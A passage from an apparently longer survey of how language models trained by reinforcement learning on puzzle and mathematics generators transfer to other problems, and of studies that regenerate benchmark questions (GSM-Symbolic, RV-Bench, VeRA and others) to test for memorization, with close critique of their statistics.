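The form of training may also matter. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) uses 1,422 of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals to test models trained on counterfactual questions from another generator. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did significantly better than models trained to answer directly. The order was reversed on the study's own counterfactual questions, which were harder.

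## Reinforcement learning of language models on puzzle and mathematics generators

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. This requires many problems whose answers a program can check, and a generator can supply an unlimited number of them. The model writes a solution to each new problem and receives a reward if its final answer is correct. As with game levels, the model may overfit to the generator instead of learning the skill, so the important measure is how much of its improvement carries over to problems from other sources.

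Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training pushes the model toward the right ones. If all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

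### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of mathematics problems at roughly the level of a competition for strong high-school students. Each generator centres on one solution strategy. In most experiments they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems from the two easiest difficulty levels. They then tested it on three kinds of problem it had not been trained on.

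The mildest change is to test the model on a harder problem from the same generator. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles inside a regular octagon has to count those inside a twelve-sided figure.

A test departs further from the training problems when it combines two skills the model has practised separately. For example, the model trains on one set of problems about finding the greatest common factor of two whole numbers and another about finding the real roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common factor of two polynomials.

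The last kind of test calls for a new method. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be made by scaling and adding the others. In training, the model finds the rank of matrices of irregular numbers, usually by subtracting rows from one another until it can count the independent rows that remain. A test problem gives a large checkerboard of ones and zeros. Anyone who notices that it has only two different rows can see that its rank is 2 without doing the subtraction.

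| Test | Problem | Before training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Logic puzzles, one level up | about 30% | +53 points |
| Harder | Greatest common factor, one level up | 6% | +4 points |
| Combined | Rotated polygons with pattern matching | 5% | +15 points |
| Combined | Matrix rank with shuffled letters | 30% | +8 points |
| New method | Rank of patterned matrices | 70% | −30 points |

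The model also improved on harder problems, but usually by less than at the trained levels. Logic puzzles gained 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points one level up, while geometry gained 31 points at the trained levels and only 8 above them. For a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average gains were 51 and 24 points, so about half the improvement carried over to the next level. However, after training on levels 1 to 4 of the common-factor problems, the model solved only 3% at level 5, the same as before training.

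Accuracy on combined problems improved little in most settings, even when accuracy on the separate skills improved a lot. Accuracy on rotated polygons alone rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on the combined problem about common factors of polynomials did not improve. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model had fitted patterns specific to each generator. They may be right, but their example also requires something the training problems don't teach. The greatest common factor of its two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a solver who only compares the polynomials' real roots will miss it.

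The tests of combined skills and new methods are also small, with 20 to 50 problems each. One problem is therefore worth 2 to 5 points, and the gain of 8 points in the table could easily be chance. For one pair of skills, the researchers retrained the model with other skills in place of the relevant ones. The gain of 15 points fell to 5 or 2 when they replaced one skill, and became a loss of 3 when they replaced both. This is some evidence that the model combined what it had learned, at least for that pair.

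The 30-point loss on patterned matrices is the clearest sign of overfitting in the study. Accuracy on ordinary matrices rose by 56 points in the same run, so the model became much better at the generator's version of the task and worse at another. In most other tests of new methods, accuracy was low before training and near zero after it. It had little room to fall, so these tests provide little evidence of whether training did harm.

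*OMEGA* also contains scores for four frontier models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The scores fell from near-perfect to near zero as difficulty rose. Those models are long out of date, and they were tested without training on the generators, so their scores don't show whether such training carries over.

### Joining generators together

A developer with many generators can train a model on a mix of them, hoping that no single set of habits will work on all of them. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with joining the generators into chains, a method they call RACES.

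Two generators can be chained if the first one's answer is the type of input the second one takes. Suppose one task is to add up the even numbers in a list, and another is to find the largest prime factor of a number. For the list 4, 7, 10, 1, the first task gives 14, and the second then gives 7. A program can compute the answer to the whole chain by running both steps, and it can extend the chain with any other task that starts from a number. The number of possible chains grows very fast with their length.

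RACES turns its material into problems of four forms:

- The model works through a chain and reports every intermediate answer. Its reward is the share of steps it completes before the first mistake.
- The model solves several unrelated problems in one response and gets the average of their rewards.
- The model sees the starting value, the final value and the steps in shuffled order, and has to find an order that works.
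- The model does the same with extra steps mixed in that don't belong.

The program discards steps that crash or take too long. It also discards steps whose result is 0 or 1, presumably because a model could guess such answers.

Xiang and colleagues trained models on the same pool of 300 generators, used either separately or joined, with the same number of problems and training steps. They tested the models on six benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, logic, long documents and instruction following. The table gives the average scores.

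| Model | Before training | Separate generators | Joined generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

For the DeepSeek model, training on separate generators added only 0.6 points, while training on joined ones added 3.1. About two fifths of this difference comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Separate training lowered the IFEval score from 70.6 to 69.3, while joined training raised it to 74.6. Training on long, many-part problems may help a model follow instructions without making it much better at reasoning. On the other benchmarks, joined training was ahead by 1.2 to 2.3 points.

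The advantage on Qwen3-14B was only 1 point. The researchers averaged over repeated tests but not repeated training runs, so it's hard to know how much of the advantage a second training run would reproduce.

The researchers tracked the smallest model during training. Its reward rose faster and stayed higher throughout with separate generators than with joined ones, but its benchmark average soon levelled off at about 50.5. With joined generators, the benchmark average kept rising to 51.9. A developer who compared only the rewards would therefore have chosen the separate generators, despite their lower benchmark average.

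Xiang and colleagues describe the first pattern as overfitting to the training problems. The plateau only partly supports this explanation. Joined problems are harder, so we should expect lower rewards on them whatever the model learns. The benchmark average also stopped rising but hardly fell, which would also happen if the separate problems had become too easy to teach the model anything more.

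### Training on one kind of puzzle

Picture puzzles show more directly how narrow a gain can be. In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of puzzle from ordinary photographs. In Jigsaw the model puts shuffled tiles back in place, in PatchFit it picks the piece that fills a hole, and in Rotation it identifies how far the picture has been turned. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on each kind of puzzle alone and on a mixture. The last column gives the average score on nine benchmarks, which cover mathematics with images and questions about pictures.

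| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation | Nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 | 67.8 |
| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixture | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 | 67.0 |

Training on a single puzzle improved the model's score on that puzzle but raised its score on the others by no more than half a point. Training on Jigsaw lowered the Rotation score by 19 points. The model trained on a mixture of all three puzzles did well on each, but this doesn't show that variety prepares a model for a fourth puzzle. The results do hint that combining puzzles can help. The mixture contained about 10,000 Rotation puzzles, an eighth of the number in the Rotation-only training set, yet the model trained on it scored 12 points higher on Rotation than the model trained on Rotation alone.

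The model that lost 19 points on Rotation gained almost 3 on the outside benchmarks, as the last column shows. Failure to transfer from one puzzle to another is therefore a poor guide to whether training helps elsewhere.

Some of that gain on outside benchmarks may only repair a weakness in how the model responds to the test prompt. Prompting the untrained model to write out its reasoning before answering lowered its average on the six picture benchmarks from 74.9 to 72.9. The Jigsaw model scored 75.7 with reasoning, 2.8 points above the untrained model with reasoning but only 0.8 above the untrained model answering directly.

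Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, ran a broader version of this experiment with image-based generators in six categories. They trained one model per category on all but two of that category's generators, then tested each model on the two held-out generators from every category. The table shows the change in points from the untrained model, with training categories as rows and test categories as columns.

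| | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

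Training on one category improved performance on another in 25 of 30 cases. Three of the five losses came from training on geometry. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry problems only require reading one number off a picture, and that this habit hurts performance on tasks that need step-by-step work. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The paper's ranking of the training categories is less reliable. The paper adds up each row's gains and reports that Cognition transfers most broadly, with 33.1 points, but 16.7 of those points are Cognition's gain on itself. Without each category's gain on itself, Algorithms leads with 27.8 points and Cognition drops to second from last, above Geometry, which is last in both rankings.

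The columns also differ more than one might expect if the model were learning specific skills. Every kind of training raised the Logic score by at least 5.8 points, and training on algorithms or puzzles raised it slightly more than training on logic did. Something common to all six training sets, such as giving the answer in the required form, may explain part of this.

Transfer was more uneven between games that take many moves. A model trained on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a frozen lake without falling through the ice, improved from 0.3 to 97.7 on that game, but its score on 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles, fell from 0.2 to −2.5. Training on Minesweeper, by contrast, raised the FrozenLake score to 45.3. Like the small game-playing agents in CoinRun, these models became very good at the games they trained on, and their results on other games depended on whether the same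 strategies worked there.

### From puzzles to hard mathematics

The most direct evidence that skill learned from a puzzle generator can transfer to other kinds of problem comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They further trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on only four kinds of grid puzzle. In one of them, Bridges, the player connects islands so that each has the right number of bridges. The added training contained no mathematics problems, but the model had learned mathematics earlier.

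The model could solve none of the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore began by training it to imitate correct solutions written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. They then tried two versions of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only progress on the puzzle, and the other added a bonus for correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write after imitation training alone.

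The tests were OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and AIME25, a competition with 30 problems. The table gives the accuracy of single attempts and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME25, one attempt | AIME25, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
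| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| After plain reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

Single-attempt accuracy on AIME25 roughly tripled without any added mathematics, which is hard to explain as fitting a puzzle generator. Nearly all of the gain came from imitating puzzle solutions by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. The model learned from them to write long solutions that include checks of their steps, and it then did the same in mathematics. The generator only supplied the puzzles and confirmed the answers.

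Reinforcement learning accounts for 13 of the 20 points gained on OlymMATH-Hard with 32 attempts per problem. This is the paper's main evidence that rewards on puzzles extend what a model can do in mathematics, but it rests on few correct solutions. Out of 3,200 attempts, the model was correct 86 times after imitation, 91 times after plain reinforcement learning and 104 times after reinforcement learning with the bonus. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the plain version didn't, but only 24 of its 512 attempts on them were correct.

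Results this close to zero depend a good deal on luck. A problem that a model solves in 2% of attempts has a 48% chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts, so a repeat of the test would produce a somewhat different list of solved problems. Maniparambil and colleagues report the version with the bonus at the point in training where its mathematics results were best, which tends to overstate its performance. The rise from 16% to 36% over the whole procedure looks reliable, but the separate steps of 6 and 7 points from reinforcement learning are much less certain.

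The same models also did better on *OMEGA*'s own tests. With 32 attempts, the share of combined-skill problems solved rose from about 44% to 60%, and the share of new-method problems from 31% to 45%. Most of the improvement again came from imitation, and plain reinforcement learning added nothing further on either test. The model failed 34 of the 100 new-method problems at every stage, which supports the suspicion that many of these problems are too hard to reveal a change in a model of this size.

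The researchers also used a second model to classify passages of the written solutions by type. On OlymMATH-Hard, plain reinforcement learning reduced the number of passages that try out a tentative idea by 70% and those that abandon an idea and go back by 80%. They attribute this to the model becoming good enough at the training puzzles for its first approach to work. Trying alternatives then wastes effort on the puzzles, but on hard mathematics the first approach often fails. If this is right, a model can overfit to a generator by learning how often it needs to switch approaches. The bonus restored much of this behaviour, and the resulting model averaged 57% on the training puzzles, compared with 64% for the plain version. As with RACES, the training set-up that did better on the generator's problems did worse on other problems.

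### Gains across categories in Reasoning Gym and RLVE

Stojanovski and colleagues used Reasoning Gym, the library of more than 100 generators, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time, with no imitation stage, and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. Some scores fell slightly. For example, training on algebra lowered its score on ARC-style grid puzzles by 2.3 points.

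These are the largest gains between categories in any of the experiments here, and they may reflect both better reasoning and familiarity with the answer format. All the tasks belong to one library and share conventions for stating answers. The researchers note that rewards jumped early in training partly because the model learned the required format. Their test scores count only correct answers, but an automatic check can still reject a correct answer in the wrong format. The starting score of 0.8% in geometry may therefore partly reflect answers the checker could not read.

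Benchmarks from outside the library avoid some of this problem. The researchers trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |

GSM8K contains school word problems and MATH contains competition problems, all written by people. The 9.7-point gain on MATH is far too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error is about 0.7 points. The gains on GSM8K are smaller than their standard errors. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples, which show a model how to lay out its answer, while the MATH prompt included none. Part of the MATH gain could therefore again come from better presentation, although MATH is also harder and leaves more room to improve.

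RLVE is an even larger collection, with 400 generators according to Meng and colleagues. It adjusts the difficulty of its problems to the model during training. Xiang and colleagues write that RLVE gave better results than much larger fixed datasets and showed that more generators bring significant gains.

### What separates wide gains from narrow ones

In RACES, the number of generators mattered less than that account of RLVE would suggest. For Qwen3-4B, going from 50 separate generators to 300 raised the benchmark average from 50.2 to 50.4. Joining generators together gave 50.8 with 50 of them and 51.9 with 300. More generators may have helped in RLVE because its problems get harder as the model improves, so they continue to produce both successes and failures.

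It is less clear whether joined problems help because of their structure or because they are harder. A joined problem can contain up to twelve tasks, so a model trained on the same number of problems does more work. A fairer comparison would make the separate problems equally demanding, for example with longer lists. When Xiang and colleagues used only step-by-step chains and varied their length, the average ranged from 50.7 to 51.2, with the best result at five steps, compared with 51.9 for the mixture of problem forms. This suggests that variety is part of the explanation, though half a point is close to the smallest difference that one training run can show.

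A model learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard. Sun and colleagues trained mostly on the two easiest levels because the model needed some successes to learn from. Qwen3-4B earned almost no reward on the form of RACES problem with extra steps mixed in, so the researchers left that form out for that model.

A model's prior knowledge may matter as much as the generator. The two models trained on Reasoning Gym's mathematics started within 4 points of each other on MATH, yet one gained 9.7 points and the other 1.1. The model that gained less had trained for longer, 800 steps compared with 600. Both trained on problems from the same categories, so a developer who tried only one model would have judged the generators quite differently depending on which one it was.

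## Observations of released models on regenerated benchmark questions

Outsiders usually cannot run controlled training experiments on a released model, but they can compare its scores on old and new questions. A researcher turns a well-known benchmark question into a template, generates new versions with different names or numbers, and checks whether the model does worse on them, as it would if it had only memorized the original answer.

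One question in MATH, the benchmark of competition problems, asks for the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random. For *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters containing exactly two E's. In a string of n letters, the E's can occupy n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and n − 1 of those pairs are adjacent. The probability that the E's are apart is therefore 1 − 2/n, which is 5/7 for SIXTEEN. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

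### What a gap of 58% meant in 2024

Srivastava and colleagues rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, enough to include every question that any of their models had solved. They reported "reasoning gaps" from 58.35% for GPT-4 to 80.31% for the worst model. These figures are relative drops, not percentage points:

gap = (original accuracy − consistent accuracy) / original accuracy

A question counts toward consistent accuracy only if the model solves the original and all three new versions. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals (25.98%) and was consistent on 541 questions (10.82%), so its gap, the drop as a share of original accuracy, is 15.16 / 25.98 = 58.35%. The researchers had found nothing to vary in 239 of those 541 questions, so the "new versions" were identical to the original. GPT-4 was consistent on 302 (28%) of the other 1,060 originals it solved.

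This gap cannot be negative. A lucky answer to an original question widens it, but a lucky answer to a new version has no effect if the model missed the original. A model that had memorized nothing and had an independent 75% chance of answering each version correctly would show a gap of 1 − 0.75³ = 58%.

But this kind of luck is not the main explanation. The imaginary model's gap would grow from 25% with one new version per question to 44% with two. In the real data, the gap was already close to its final value with one new version. The models mostly failed the same questions every time, so either they had memorized many originals or many of the new versions were much harder.

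One MATH question asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2. The solutions are −2 and 1, but the official answer lists only 1. Srivastava and colleagues found models whose answers matched faulty official answers like this one, and the matches disappeared on new, corrected versions of the questions. This hints at memorization but doesn't prove it, because a model could easily overlook −2 independently.

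One of the published programs can generate versions that are harder than the original question. The original has two spinners with single-digit labels and asks how likely their product is to be an even two-digit number. The program can ask for products of up to ten digits. It can also produce a contradictory question by listing more than four labels for a spinner that the text describes as having four sections. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that its correct answer to the original was spurious, but "no solution" is a sensible reply to a question that contradicts itself.

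The models also answered without special prompting to reason step by step. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompting to shrink the gaps.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known study of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, and generated 50 versions of each. It then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

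Scores varied across the new versions of the test. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. The drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless hypothesized that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

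The spread between tests is no larger than chance would produce. A model with a true accuracy of 80% varies by about 4 points either way on 100 independent questions, and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart. (The expected spread is smaller if some questions are easy for the model in every version.)

All 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so the count of 21 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it would be if their results were independent. Independent coin flips give at least 21 heads out of 25 about once in 2,200 tries. If the originals happen to be slightly easier than the average version from the same templates, nearly every model will do better on them, and testing more models won't correct this.

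*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) uses *GSM-Symbolic* as its example of weak statistics. A later version of *GSM-Symbolic* cites the critique, but its main text still presents the variation in scores as a sign of fragile reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) is a fuller reanalysis. It retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty, and resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times to see how much the estimated drop depended on the choice of questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

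That result weakens the original claim but does not refute it. At the usual 5% threshold, about one model in 20 would show a significant result by chance, so 8 models is still a lot, although the models' results are not independent. A drop that is not significant may also be real, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop.

Długosz and colleagues then checked whether the new numbers made the questions harder. They found a clear shift toward larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers close to those in GSM8K and judged that their range had not grown significantly. At the size threshold where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers above the threshold is 12 percentage points higher in the new versions. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant for 4 of the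 8 models.

When the prompt asked models to write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer, large numbers no longer had a significant effect. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop on new versions also disappeared, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not do the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training. But the drop for these two models was significant only with the original prompt, so sensitivity to the prompt's format may be part of the cause.

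### Clauses that were supposed to be irrelevant

*GSM-Symbolic* also tested models on questions with an added irrelevant clause. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted these five and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models' accuracy fell by much more. School word problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need, so this test covers a gap in the original benchmark similar to the one in the apples generator.

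*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, a language model wrote 945 new ones. The tested models again lost many points. Another language model then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the questions. On those, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

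In a typical rejected clause, reviewers had later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which a careful reader would take into account. The GPT-4o version tested already existed when the original paper appeared, so progress in the models cannot explain the improvement on approved questions. The improvement probably comes from better questions, or from the filter keeping the easier ones. A second checker approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first, so even competent judges disagree about what is irrelevant, but the drop was near zero on both sets of approved questions.

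### Results for newer models

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced RV-Bench, taking more care to keep new versions as hard as the originals. It has 230 programs with five new versions each. The researchers drew half from MATH and half from programming exercises on the LeetCode website, rewriting the exercises as mathematics problems. They controlled the size of the numbers by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors.

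| Model | MATH, original | MATH, new | LeetCode, original | LeetCode, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 46.4% | 33.0% | 27.1% |

All 33 models did worse on the new versions of both halves, with an average drop of 9.9 points for MATH and 9.8 for LeetCode. The similar drops are a reason to doubt Hong and colleagues' suggestion that contamination is a cause. They chose LeetCode because models were unlikely to have seen its exercises as mathematics problems, so if memorized answers caused the drop, it should be smaller for LeetCode than for MATH.

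Models may have memorized the sample answers that accompany the programming exercises. People who write problems may also choose numbers that work out neatly, so random numbers would make the problems harder even when they are no larger.

RV-Bench also shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is defined. GPT-4o's accuracy on the MATH half fell by 6.8 points, a relative drop of 8%. But it solved all five new versions of only 57.4% of the questions, a relative drop of 31% by that stricter standard. This is still much less than the 58% drop for GPT-4 a year earlier, although the questions and prompts were different.

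Cheng and colleagues used VeRA, their method for turning questions into generators, to test 16 leading models from late 2025. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, Beyond-AIME contains harder mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | Original questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new versions | Change |
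|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 79.3% | 79.4% | +0.1 points |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 points |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 points |

The gaps between models' scores on original and regenerated questions have shrunk. On school mathematics, where the debate began, leading models no longer show a gap on average. Only Kimi-K2-thinking still lost many points on GSM8K, falling from 95.0% to 86.6%. A gap of about a point may remain undetected, because rewriting also removed faulty questions, which makes the new versions easier to score well on. The share of questions that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed fell from 2.12% to 0.76%. On AIME the gaps were still large. Much stronger models have appeared since late 2025, and their gaps may be different.

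Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger drop on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 to familiarity, since the 2024 questions had been public for a year longer and both sets were rewritten the same way. GPT-5.1, for example, lost 16.7 points on the 2024 questions and 0.3 on the 2025 questions. The comparison is good in principle, but each year has only 30 questions. If rewriting made a few of the 2024 questions harder, all 16 models would lose points on them.

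At least one regenerated question was harder than the original. The original involves random two-colourings of the corners of a regular octagon, of which there are 2⁸ = 256. Gemini 3 Pro solved it but failed a version with a 12-sided figure, which has 4,096 colourings and requires working through more cases. Cheng and colleagues call the two versions logically equivalent and take the failure as a sign of memorization, but a person working by hand would also make more mistakes on the larger figure.

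Another of their examples is better evidence, because the new version is much easier. The original problem is to count the ways to place black and white chips on a 5 × 5 grid under certain rules, and DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 902. The new version uses a grid with one row and two columns, for which the answer is 2 and both arrangements are easy to list. The model answered 5, which is correct for a 2 × 2 grid, so it had apparently learned to treat the grid in this problem as square.

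In *BeyondBench*, Gaurav Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of program-generated task, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible items. On the hardest group of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21% and Llama-3.3-70B 27.16%. The questions have no published originals, so the study can't measure a gap between scores on original and regenerated versions. Low scores may only mean that the problems are hard, and a model could still score well by fitting the generator.

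### What a missing gap can hide

A drop in score on new versions can have several causes besides memorized answers, including larger numbers, untidy numbers and faulty templates. If the new versions are as hard as the originals and the score doesn't drop, little of the model's score can come from memorized answers. On Beyond-AIME, for example, the models were at 58%, so they had plenty of room to do worse on new versions, but they hardly did.

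ICLR Blogposts' *The Illusion of Mastery* goes further and claims that an endless stream of new tasks makes rote memorization "mathematically impossible". This may be true of individual answers, but not of shortcuts like the one in the apples test. A model trained on thousands of versions of the SIXTEEN question could learn to subtract 2 from the number of letters and divide the result by the number of letters. Because the program always uses exactly two E's, this rule gives the right answer to the original and to every version the program can produce, so a comparison of old and new items would find no gap. The rule fails on a seven-letter string with three E's, where it gives 5/7 but the probability that no two E's are adjacent is 2/7.

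Spiesberger and colleagues showed how training can raise scores on old and new items together. They split each of three benchmarks in half: MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories), MBPP (short programming tasks) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). They then trained Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the questions or versions that pose the same problem differently, with worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Finally, they tested Olmo 3 on the original questions from both halves.

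| Benchmark | Training | Half used in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None added | – | 66.0% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Regenerated versions | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP | None added | – | 46.4% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Equivalent versions | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | None added | – | 36.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
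| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% |

Training on copies of MuSR questions raised accuracy by more than 20 points, but the seen and unseen halves ended up within a point of each other. Comparing only the two halves would therefore suggest that the copies had made no difference. The same comparison would detect training on exact copies of MBPP questions, which left a gap of 14 points.

The effect also appeared when copies were rare. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the Olmo 3 data that about 4 in 10,000 training examples pose the same problem as a given MBPP question. They trained three models on 10,000 examples each, including four regenerated versions of every question in one half of MuSR. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on the same data without the regenerated questions.

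It is less certain that these gains were shallow. On TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective stories, the Olmo 3 models from the MuSR experiment that used half the benchmark did not improve, but they scored close to random guessing throughout, so a modest improvement in skill might not have been visible. Training on equivalent versions of MBPP questions raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained copies of the test.

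The two halves of MuSR contain different problems, whereas the versions of a problem in a study like *GSM-Symbolic* differ only in names and numbers. Training that carries over between different problems should usually also carry over between versions of the same problem. Companies also have good reason to train on such versions. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often deliberately create reworded training examples, and Cheng and colleagues recommend VeRA as a source of training data.

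The lack of a gap between scores on the old and new versions of GSM8K could therefore reflect either real skill at school mathematics or training on many similar questions. Real skill is more likely for leading models, since they also solve much harder problems of other kinds. Comparing the two versions cannot distinguish these explanations, just as GPT-5.5's nearly equal scores on old and new CLadder questions could not.

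### An experiment with published and withheld seeds

PARAMETR-Bench generates physics tasks for AI agents. To study leaks, its developer has published four seeds and the data they produce, hoping that future models will train on them, and has kept four other seeds private. Four models attempted both sets of tasks in May 2026, and the developer plans to test newer models in about a year.

The design removes the main weakness of the studies above. Both sets come from the same generator with the same settings, and nobody picked the published items for being neat or easy. If a later model does clearly better on the published seeds, it probably trained on them.

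It cannot detect that a model has learned the generator. Let s be the score that a model earns through skill, g what it gains from knowing the generator's habits, and m what it gains from remembering particular items. Then, apart from sampling noise:

- score on published seeds = s + g + m
- score on private seeds = s + g
- difference = m

A gain g that raises both scores equally cancels out when they are compared, however large it is. The generator's code is public, so a model developer could produce such a gain by training on thousands of other generated tasks. Equal scores would therefore be evidence only that the model had not memorized the four published seeds to any useful extent, although PARAMETR-Bench would count them as evidence that the framework resists contamination even after direct exposure.

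In a task about particle collisions, the agent is meant to read a detector's layout from an image. On one seed, Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened the image and instead worked out the layout from the collision data, an approach the developer had not considered. This worked only because of a simplification stated in the task. The developer accepts the solution as valid but notes that the approach would rarely work in practice. A model that learned to rely on it would do equally well on published and private seeds.

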